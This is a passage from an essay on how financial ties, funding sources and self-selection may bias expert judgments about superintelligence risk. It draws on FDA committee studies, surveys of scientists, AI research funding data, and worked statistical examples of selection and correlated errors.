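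### Votes on drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and many of those experts have worked for drug companies. These committees are a closer parallel to deferring to experts on superintelligence than drug trials are, because their members give judgments that others rely on. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

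Pham-Kanter's results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with financial ties votes for the drug's sponsor with the odds for a member without ties. The table's last column converts them into percentages, assuming that half of the members without ties vote for the sponsor.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Share voting for the sponsor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | – | 50% |
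| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

FDA advisory committee members with financial ties only to the sponsor leaned towards it, while those who also had ties to competitors showed no detectable lean. This may be because a doctor paid by five companies loses little by voting against one of them, and may even please the other four. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) adds that members who took speaking fees or similar payments from both sides were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties.

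The difference between the odds ratios of 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be chance, because both have wide margins of error. The result for advisory boards is more striking, and it may reflect the role as well as the fee, since board members have spent time helping the company succeed.

Other studies of the same committees found smaller effects. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted the FDA to exclude members with large conflicts, studied 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the group found only a weak relationship between conflicts and votes, and concluded that excluding those members would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes later research that also found little practical effect on the committees' decisions.

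These findings are more compatible than they seem. Typically only about 13% of the people at a meeting had a conflict, or one or two members of a panel of twelve. If each of them is ten percentage points more likely to vote yes, the expected number of yes votes rises by less than 0.2, which rarely changes a majority. If all twelve had conflicts, it would rise by more than one, and if all twelve had sat on the sponsor's advisory boards, by about four. A panel drawn from the staff of frontier AI companies would be much closer to those cases than to a normal FDA committee.

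### Experts judging their own technology

Drug trials and committee votes concern single products. Surveys of toxicologists and nuclear scientists are a closer comparison for AI, because the experts judged how dangerous a whole technology is.

Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology for *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992). Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government did, though the two groups had similar training and access to the same journals. The toxicologists also disagreed sharply about how well animal tests predict harm to people, so a financial interest could easily have influenced their judgments.

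Slovic reports in *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science* (1999) that toxicologists in industry had somewhat more confidence than their colleagues in animal tests in general, but many lost that confidence when asked about a test showing that a chemical caused cancer. This is what one would expect if people examine unwelcome evidence more critically. There may be good scientific reasons to distrust animal cancer tests in particular, but academic toxicologists knew those reasons too.

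Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers, with an emphasis on nuclear waste, for *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993). Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state and local government saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than business consultants and scientists at private laboratories or federal organisations.

The federal scientists would not have profited from a nuclear waste site the way a contractor might, yet they were on the same side as private industry. The federal government was responsible for finding somewhere to put the waste, and the states would have had to live with it. Scientists' opinions seem to have followed their employer's mission at least as closely as its profits, which fits the finding that Moore's agents leaned towards their clients however they were paid. This suggests that working for a nonprofit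 or a government laboratory whose job was to build a superintelligence would not make a researcher impartial about whether to build one.

Scientists' views also varied by field, not just by employer. Life scientists saw more risk from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Money doesn't obviously explain this difference. Physicists may have understood reactors better, or they may have liked the technology more to begin with. The survey can't separate these explanations or show which group was right. In the valuation experiment, agents on both sides missed a benchmark of $14 million, but there was no comparable figure for nuclear waste. The academics may have overestimated the danger, the consultants may have underestimated it, or both.

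### What else could explain the gaps

Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and national correspondent for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, is among the best-known critics of this literature. In a series of three articles that began with *Reconnecting the Dots* (2015), she argued that moral disgust at industry money was stronger than the evidence of harm to patients justified, and that strict rules could prevent useful collaboration. Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, all former editors at the journal, objected in the *BMJ* the same year. They pointed out that people expect judges to step aside from cases in which they could gain financially. This is a fair argument for having rules, but it isn't evidence of how often money changes experts' judgments.

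The sceptics are right that sponsored trials are no less rigorous than others. Cochrane found no difference between the two on most standard checks of method, and sponsored trials more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. Companies can afford larger trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit, and they have good reason to test only drugs that look promising. Either practice would produce more favourable results without bias.

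But companies' choice of promising drugs can't explain everything. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), by Stephan Heres and colleagues, examined company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90% of the trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Each company may have picked a promising drug, but the drugs cannot all be better than one another. The Cochrane review also found that conclusions matched results only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. A company that had simply backed a better drug would not need to write conclusions that went beyond its data.

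Excluding people with ties may also exclude the people who know most. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), another analysis of FDA committees, notes that ties to industry may go with expertise, and tries to estimate each member's skill separately from their bias. If companies hire the best specialists as consultants, some of what looks like bias towards the sponsor may be better judgment about drugs. This could explain part of the pattern in committee votes, though it can't easily explain the antipsychotic trials. Losing expertise is a more serious worry in AI, where many of the people who best understand frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

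The most damaging objection to the surveys is self-selection. A toxicologist who thinks most chemicals are safe will probably be happier at a chemical company, and the company will probably be happier to hire them. Kraus and Barke each questioned people only once, so neither survey can show whether the job changed the opinion or the opinion led to the job. The experiments avoid this problem by assigning roles at random, but the roles were brief and most participants were students. Together, the surveys and experiments make it likely that employment changes some opinions, but they don't show how much of the difference in opinion between people with different employers this explains.

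### How much carries over to AI

The bias that comes from a person's role should affect AI researchers at least as much as auditors. Accounting rules left the auditors room for judgment, and estimating the chance of losing control of a superintelligence leaves far more. An hour of working for one side was also enough to sway the agents in the valuation experiments, whereas AI company staff work for their side for years, among colleagues who want the same outcome.

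AI researchers do have one reason to be accurate that those agents lacked, which is that they may die with everyone else if they wrongly judge a superintelligence to be safe. This probably makes them think harder than anyone would for a $3 bonus, and it may lead some to look for arguments against their own position. But people who never suspect that their estimate is biased will not try to correct it, however much they have to lose.

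The evidence on experts with ties to several firms applies poorly to the question of whether to prohibit superintelligence. A professor who consults for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may well be fair when comparing the safety of their models, because the professor has no special reason to favor one company. But all three companies stand to lose from a prohibition, so the influence of their payments would not cancel out. The professor would be in much the same position as an FDA committee member with ties only to the sponsor.

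We also cannot use the sizes of these effects to calculate how much to discount AI experts' judgments. The Cochrane ratio describes how often trials favour a product, and there is no sensible way to use it to correct an expert's 5% estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Even the direction of the bias is less certain, since an AI company, unlike a drug company, might gain when its product seems dangerous. Mistakes are also easier to correct in medicine, because independent researchers can repeat a trial, whereas nobody can run repeated trials of superintelligence to measure how often it escapes control.

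For ordinary AI research, a comparison like Cochrane's should be possible. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 28% had at least one author from industry, rising to more than a third in 2024. They counted these ties but didn't test whether the ties affected the findings. They suggest that later work could compare researchers' papers before and after they join a company, which would help separate the effect of the job from self-selection. The main conferences don't require authors to declare conflicts of interest, so Bosten and Kleinberg had to rely on the affiliations printed on the papers, which leave out shareholdings and consulting work.

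## Research funding from AI companies and from AI safety donors

An academic who has never worked for an AI company may still depend on one for grants, computing time or access to models. A safety researcher at a nonprofit may depend just as heavily on one or two rich donors who fear AI. Both have a funder they could disappoint, so the same questions apply to both kinds of funding.

### Company money in universities

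The best-known count of company funding is the Grey Hoodie study. Abdalla and Abdalla looked for funding from 14 technology companies on the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could determine the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received a grant or award directly from one of the companies. When they also counted doctoral fellowships, internships and past jobs, the share with some tie rose to 84%.

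The other 118 professors had published too little about their funding to be classified. The 52% would fall to 29% if none of them took company money and rise to 73% if all of them did. The four computer science departments are among the richest in North America, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them.

Of the 33 professors who had published on the ethics of AI and whose histories the researchers could establish, 32 had some financial tie to the companies, though an internship years earlier was enough to count. Nineteen of the 33 (58%) had received direct funding, the same share as among all AI professors (48 of 83). The companies therefore do not seem to have singled out ethicists, at least at these universities.

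Counts of papers give lower figures, partly because a professor with one company grant also writes papers that it didn't fund. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers had company funding and 51% had public or nonprofit funding. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) found acknowledgments of companies in 15–20% of purely academic papers. Only three of the more than 10,000 papers searched contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

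Public funders therefore still support far more academic AI research than companies do, but company-funded papers have disproportionate influence. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Companies may be funding better research, or researchers who were already prominent.

Co-authorship is more common than funding. Bosten and Kleinberg found a company author on 28% of language-processing papers. Most of these were collaborations, since company staff alone wrote only 2.7% of all the papers. A professor who writes with company staff may have to get the paper through the company's internal review. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

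All these counts probably miss a lot. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) found that of 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals, 49% had an author with a recent tie to a technology company, but only 20% revealed a tie. They also compared some journal editors' CVs with the public record, and found that the record showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

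None of these studies tests whether company money changes what academics believe about the risks of superintelligence. The social media study comes closest, because it covers what researchers with company ties chose to study. These researchers were over-represented in research on why users share false news and under-represented in research on how the platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show funding caused this. Hagendorff and Meding found that company papers considered social impact no less than academic papers did, which is some evidence against a general bias in AI research.

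### Computing power and access to models

Universities also depend on companies for more than grants. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They found that industry increasingly dominated computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Companies hired almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. In image recognition, the average company model in 2021 was 29 times the size of the average academic one.

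The loss of researchers seems to have slowed since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that all of the growth went to academia. But by Stanford HAI's count, companies still produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced only one, although academics wrote about two-thirds of AI publications in 2024.

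Academics therefore mostly study models that companies have built. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) sampled 100 papers from a leading language-processing conference in 2022. Of the 50 written only by academics, 43 used a pre-trained model, and companies had made nearly all such models. The paper describes this as reliance and says it does not prove that companies have captured the field.

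How much power this gives a company depends on how it releases the model. Researchers who have downloaded a model can keep using it, whatever they publish. But companies released 45 of the notable models of 2025 through an API, an online connection that they control, so they can raise the price, withdraw the model or suspend an account. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of suspension was discouraging independent safety testing, and asked companies to promise not to punish researchers who tested in good faith.

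A company's control over access can extend to the design of studies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a large social media study that Meta carried out with outside academics. Every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and the study's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

Companies also give researchers computing credits, which are vouchers for time on the companies' machines or use of their models. OpenAI has offered academics up to $1,000 in credits to study its models. Amazon's cloud business contributed credits to a public fund for alignment research that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in 2025. A $1,000 voucher probably won't change anyone's opinion of superintelligence, but losing access to the best models could end a research project. Studies of funding rarely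 count either credits or model access.

This dependence is greatest for researchers who test how frontier models behave, whereas philosophers can argue that superintelligence would be dangerous without any company's permission. Those tests produce some of the most useful evidence about risk.

### How funding can shift a field without changing anyone's mind

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how money can bias a field even without influencing any of the people who receive it. The paper calls this industrial selection and uses a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats as its example.

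Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so in the 1970s suppressing them seemed a plausible way to save lives. Some researchers, like Joel Morganroth, tested a drug by checking whether it made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks. A more cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick test. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their test became standard. When one of them, Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

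In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had used the same methods before the companies paid him, and many company-funded researchers helped run the trial that exposed the danger. He and these researchers could honestly say that money had not changed their opinions.

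Holman and Bruner built a mathematical model to check whether selection alone could produce this result. It works as follows:

1. Twenty researchers compare a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time.
2. Each researcher has a fixed method, which may make either option look better or worse than it is.
3. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of the option they currently think is better. They share results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.
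4. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough.
5. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone who remains. The chance of copying a particular researcher is that researcher's share of all the trials.

In the model, modest funding from the company makes the researchers considerably less likely to settle on the better option, even though none of them lies, changes method or reacts to being paid. The funding has no effect if they all use the same method, because the company then can't choose researchers based on their method.

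A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose 20 researchers each run 75 trials of the drug and judge it by the average of everyone's results. Fifteen use a strict method that gives the true success rate of 45%, and five use a lenient method that gives 55%. The average is 47.5%, so the field correctly concludes that the drug is worse than no treatment.

Suppose a company now pays for 100 extra trials by each of the five lenient researchers. They then run 875 of the field's 2,000 trials, and the average rises to 49.4%. The field still reaches the right conclusion, but newcomers are much more likely to learn the lenient method. On average, the lenient group gains about one member for every five people who leave.

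| Stage | Lenient researchers | Their share of trials | Drug's apparent success rate | Field's conclusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Before funding | 5 of 20 | 25% | 47.5% | Worse than no treatment |
| Funding starts | 5 of 20 | 44% | 49.4% | Slightly worse |
| After about 10 departures | 7 of 20 | 56% | 50.6% | Slightly better |
| After about 25 departures | 10 of 20 | 70% | 52.0% | Better |

With the company's money, the field gets the answer wrong if just seven out of 20 researchers use the lenient method, whereas without it a majority would have to.

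Public funding can make this worse. Suppose a government agency rewards success by paying for 50 more trials for each researcher who already runs more than 100. Only the five researchers with company money qualify, and the drug's apparent success rate reaches 50% before anyone has left. Holman and Bruner found a similar effect in their simulations, where public money helped only when the agency ignored company-funded work in choosing whom to support. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds that a company can increase the effect by publicising the favourable results it has helped to multiply.

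The model shows that selection can mislead an honest field, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Real scientists argue about methods and sometimes abandon bad ones, as cardiologists eventually did. Companies do seem to concentrate their support. In the social media study, a tenth of the authors received 79% of it, measured in years of funding or collaboration. But companies might produce the same pattern if they simply wanted to work with the best researchers.

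Funders could easily shift the apparent balance of opinion on AI risk by choosing which research to support, because researchers disagree so much about method. Some judge the danger by testing today's models, while others reason about how a far more capable system would behave. Those who test models tend to find specific faults that engineers can fix, and those who reason about future systems often conclude that nobody should build such a system yet. A company that funds only the first kind of research will make the field look more relaxed, and a donor who funds only the second will make it look more alarmed, even if no researcher changes their mind.

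### The donors behind AI safety research

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has for years been the largest donor to AI safety research. Most of its money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. AsiaOne reports that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but that includes global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. Another major donor, Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, says he funded about $51 million of grants in 2024. Many of his grants go through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which focuses on threats to humanity's survival.

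These sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI, but safety researchers have had few other sources of funding. A professor whom Google turns down can apply to a government science agency, as most of their colleagues do, while a small safety nonprofit that Coefficient Giving turns down has had far fewer options, although governments and AI companies now fund more of this work. One donor's opinion can therefore matter more in AI safety than any one company's does in academic AI.

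The donors have also invested in the companies. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to AsiaOne's paraphrase of a spokesperson. If the nonprofit kept the shares, a rise in their price would no longer benefit the couple financially, but it could provide more money for their charitable causes. Tallinn had hoped to push AI companies towards safety by investing in them, but told Semafor in 2023 that he thought this had failed.

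Donors and AI companies have also had personal ties. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic with five others, and Karnofsky now works there.

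Some safety donors believed that AI could kill everyone and also owned part of a company that was building it, so they were not simply opponents of the industry. Researchers who took their money had a reason to take the danger seriously, but perhaps also to think that a careful company could manage it.

### Do the grants reward alarm?

Critics say that safety donors fund people who already believe in extreme risk, and that the resulting research makes the belief look better supported than it is. In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing a network of AI advisers in Washington, including fellows in congressional offices. Some researchers told Politico that this drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

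*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticised the methods of their own field, research on human extinction. Cremer later wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, for fear that donors would withdraw funding. This is one person's account, and the paper did appear. But if that fear was common, it has probably stopped some criticism of the field from being written, whether or not donors would have withdrawn funding.

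AI safety donors have funded some people who disagree with them. In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. Several winners argued that the danger was smaller than the funder believed. One estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would by default only pretend to share its makers' goals.

But in Holman and Bruner's terms, a prize gives a dissenter one good round, while a grant pays for extra trials in every round and lets the recipient train newcomers. The contest shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to listen to sceptics. It would be more reassuring to know how many sceptics have received several years of funding for staff and students, but there seems to be no good count.

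Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several people to assess applications separately, and favours projects that at least one of them is enthusiastic about, even if the others are not. This should protect unusual ideas better than a vote would. It will protect scepticism only if some assessors are sceptics, and the fund has largely chosen assessors who already worry about human extinction.

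Donors can also fairly defend their motives by replying that a foundation worried about AI will naturally fund people who share its worry, just as a cancer charity funds people who think cancer is worth studying. But a cancer charity doesn't need its grantees to establish that cancer exists, whereas listeners want safety researchers to tell them how large the risk from AI is. Agreement among researchers whom one donor chose is weaker evidence than the same agreement among researchers with many different funders.

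Safety donors do worse than companies on the same test in one respect, because their grants often pay for work on the disputed question itself. Most company grants to academics pay for work on vision, language or other ordinary problems, to which the professor's opinion of superintelligence is incidental.

### Charities that depend on Anthropic shares

Anthropic's stock market debut may soon change who pays for AI safety research. AsiaOne reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, in addition to the founders' pledge and staff donations. At the valuation AsiaOne gives, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. If safety research received a thousandth of that each year, or about $75 million, it would get more than Tallinn gave to all his causes in 2024.

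Nobody knows how much AI safety groups will receive from Anthropic employees' gifts. AsiaOne mentions global health and animal welfare in connection with these gifts. But many of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety movement, so safety groups can reasonably hope for a good part of the money.

An Anthropic employee might promise 25,000 shares to a small safety charity. The gift would be worth $3 million at $120 a share, and just over $2 million at the November 24 price. The charity's ability to pay its researchers the next year would then depend on Anthropic's share price, and if it campaigned successfully for a prohibition on superintelligence, its own budget could shrink. It could sell the shares as soon as it received them, but later gifts would still depend on how rich Anthropic's staff were.

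The donors' goodwill may matter more than the share price. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Some of those researchers may soon be asking Anthropic employees for money. Many employees might support them anyway, but a charity's director can't be sure of that and may tone down a report to be safe. Some employees will give through donor-advised funds, where the money is already committed to charity but the donor still recommends which charities get it.

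If this happens, the bias will be harder to recognise than the two that critics now complain about. Grants from Anthropic's staff might favour researchers who think that AI is extremely dangerous and that Anthropic is the right company to build it, and would probably not reward people for dismissing the danger. Researchers who held both views would sound as worried as any others, so a listener who expected company money to make people complacent would have no reason to suspect them.

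## How self-selection shapes expert opinion

Even if every AI researcher sold their shares and every donor with an opinion about AI stopped giving, researchers at AI companies would probably still worry less than safety researchers, because many people in the two groups disagreed before anyone paid them. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when what brings people into a group is related to the opinion in question.

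Self-selection distorts expert opinion by changing who is in the group, not by changing anyone's judgment as a conflict of interest does, so removing the financial incentive would not correct it. Nor can anyone detect it by examining a single researcher, because a safety researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% might have said the same in another career. Listeners go wrong when they hear that safety researchers put the risk at 20% on average and assume that anyone who knew as much would agree.

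### From university to the newspapers

People who think superintelligence is impossible, or centuries away, seldom devote a career to it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an early analysis of AI forecasts, argued that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter AI research. Within the field, they are also more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Their forecasts should therefore give earlier dates than those of equally well-informed outsiders.

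Safety research has its own attractions. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is by someone trained in mathematics and computer science who could already expect wealth, fun and respect from an ordinary career. "The only thing left for me to desire is cosmic significance," the writer explains, and preventing human extinction offered that. This is one person's account, but the appeal would be just as strong if the danger were imaginary.

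Experts also sort themselves by employer. An OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company. Others who are just as worried have joined Anthropic, so AI company staff don't all share the same slant. In the same discussion, another participant pointed out that employees of several rival companies each seem to think their own company would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. They cannot all be right, but people who doubt that a company would use its power better have less reason to work there.

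The people who stay also differ from those who leave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (May 2024) lists seven safety researchers known to have left OpenAI in the previous six months, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led its team on controlling superintelligence. Not all seven left by choice, since OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is also on the list, told Fortune that August that the company's staff working on long-term safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Fortune (2025) still called it an exodus when Steven Adler announced his departure the next January. Leike went to Anthropic, which presumably made OpenAI's staff a little less worried on average and Anthropic's a little more, without any change in his own views.

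Finally, the public hears from only some of the experts. Large companies usually control which employees may speak to journalists, OpenAI's exit agreements kept some former staff quiet, and surveys include only the views of people who answer them. A producer who wants a lively debate will probably invite someone who expects doom and someone who finds the idea silly, rather than a researcher who thinks the risk is about 5% and would prefer to talk about something else. The choice of whom to ask matters even without such motives. AI Impacts examined a collection of public statements about when human-level AI would arrive, and 29 of the 41 made since 2000 came from AI or AGI researchers.

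### A worked example

A made-up example shows how strong these filters can be. Suppose 10,000 graduates have taken the same courses and read the same papers. A quarter of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, half at 5%, and a quarter at 20%, for an average of 7.75%. The more worried graduates are more likely to go into safety research, and the less worried are more likely to join AI companies.

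| Estimate of the risk | Graduates | Join safety research | Join AI companies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2,500 | 25 (1% of them) | 250 (10%) |
| 5% | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 300 (6%) |
| 20% | 2,500 | 500 (20%) | 50 (2%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 625 | 600 |
| Average estimate | 7.75% | 16.8% | 4.6% |

The safety group's average is (25 × 1% + 100 × 5% + 500 × 20%) ÷ 625, or about 17%. The same calculation gives about 4.6% for the company group. On average, the safety researchers' estimate of the risk is nearly four times the company staff's, although both groups have the same evidence and nobody has changed their mind or taken a bribe.

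The two groups' biases don't cancel out. In this example, safety research attracts worried people more strongly than companies attract unworried people, so the 1,225 people in the two groups together have an average estimate of 10.8%, well above the graduates' 7.75%. A newspaper that quoted one typical person from each side for balance would be wrongly assuming that the biases cancel.

Departures widen the gap. Suppose that within a few years half of the most worried company staff resign, along with a tenth of everyone else. The remaining 520 have an average estimate of 4.0%. The company could then truthfully report that its staff had become less worried as they got to know the technology. Readers would naturally take this as evidence about the technology, but the average would have fallen only because the most worried staff resigned at a higher rate.

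A listener who knew the joining rates could correct for self-selection. In the safety group, each person who said 1% would count for 100 graduates, each who said 5% for 50, and each who said 20% for five. The weighted average is again 7.75%. But nobody has measured the real rates, and the method fails if no one with a given opinion joins. The 7.75% is also only the average estimate among all the graduates. The true risk could differ, and the quarter who said 20% may have been right.

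### Why a thousand experts may count as five

Averaging many opinions works well when people make unrelated mistakes, because guesses that are too high and too low tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove mistakes that people share. People who entered a field for similar reasons, learned from the same teachers and read the same websites probably have some of these mistakes in common.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the experts' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose each expert's error has a variance of *σ*², where variance is the usual measure of spread. The average of *n* experts then has an error variance of

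*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*.

With fully independent experts, it would be *σ*² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, meaning how many independent ones would do as well:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 experts count as 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2), or about five, independent experts.

| Experts asked | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
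|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.2, averaging 1,000 experts instead of 100 adds almost no accuracy, and even a million would be no more accurate than five independent experts. If a single expert is typically wrong by ten percentage points, the average of 1,000 experts would typically be wrong by about 4.5 points, compared with about 0.3 if their errors were independent.

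Nobody knows how correlated AI experts' errors are, since measuring them would require knowing the true risk. The 0.2 is an illustration, and not an especially pessimistic one. The formula is also too favorable to a self-selected group, because it assumes that the shared error is equally likely to be too high or too low, whereas selection can push a group's answers in the same direction every time. In the worked example, a survey that reached all 625 safety researchers would still give an average of about 17%.

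Drawing experts from more fields helps much more than adding experts from the same field. If the same 1,000 experts came from ten fields, 100 from each, and each field's shared errors were independent of the others', they would count as about 48 independent experts instead of five. The Statement on Superintelligence demands a "broad scientific consensus" on safety, and by this reasoning the number of fields in that consensus matters more than the number of scientists.

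### Temperament or evidence

The worked example assumed that all the graduates had the same evidence. But some people may join safety research because they have studied the arguments more carefully than their classmates and found them convincing. In that case the researchers' average of 17% is a better guide than the 7.75%, and a listener who corrected for self-selection would discard what the researchers had learned. Scientists who studied smoking in the 1950s were probably surer than other scientists that it caused cancer, and that was no reason to discount their opinion.

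Selection by temperament and selection by evidence look the same in a survey. Philosophers have surveyed themselves unusually often, so their field offers a way to tell the two apart. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 67% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism. But philosophers of religion, who specialise in the arguments about God, mostly disagree. In three earlier surveys collected in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018), 60% to 73% of them believed in God, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers.

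*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that we should trust specialists in the philosophy of religion on religious questions, and that the opinion of philosophers in general doesn't count for much. The same argument supports trusting safety researchers over other computer scientists. The obvious objection is that religious people are more likely to choose the philosophy of religion in the first place.

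De Cruz tested this by asking 139 philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience, while 33% mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions. Only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread a religion. Seventeen people had gone from belief to unbelief or agnosticism, and 13 had gone the other way.

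Of the 118 people who were clearly theists, atheists or agnostics, 85 were theists, including 11 who had once been atheists or agnostics. The other 33 were atheists or agnostics, including 12 who had once been believers. Ignoring people who changed more than once, about 86 of the 118 must have started out as believers, compared with 85 at the end. Years of studying the arguments barely changed the balance of opinion. If the arguments strongly favoured God, the field should have become more religious over time.

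This is good evidence that most of the specialists were believers before they entered the field, but it doesn't show that the arguments had no effect. A defender of the specialists could point out that people who started as unbelievers were more likely to switch (11 of about 32) than people who started as believers (12 of about 86). However, someone who loses their faith may also lose interest in the subject and move to another field, and De Cruz's survey would have missed them. De Cruz also warns that people often fail to notice what has influenced them, or prefer not to admit it.

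Temperament seems to influence philosophers' opinions on other subjects too. Yaden and a colleague surveyed 314 professional philosophers about their views and their psychology. Philosophers who denied free will tended to be more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. Philosophers who had had self-transcendent experiences were more likely to believe in God. Denying free will could cause depression, but depression doesn't seem to be evidence against free will.

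No one seems to have done De Cruz's study on AI safety researchers. Someone could fairly easily ask them what they thought of the risk before they read the main arguments, and ask the same of people who read the arguments but went to work on something else. The results might well look better than they do for religion. Few people are raised to believe that superintelligence is dangerous, so more safety researchers must have acquired the belief as adults, and some presumably did so by reading arguments. But people can also be drawn to an argument because it implies that their own skills are important.

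### Specialists and forecasters

For AI, most of the evidence comes from comparing groups with different backgrounds. AI Impacts found that the typical AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, and that those other researchers expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field. It concluded that published forecasts were probably too early by something like decades, but conceded that the researchers might know more.

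In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute later found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). For example, the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is the opposite of what we would expect if enthusiasm had led the experts to predict progress too early.

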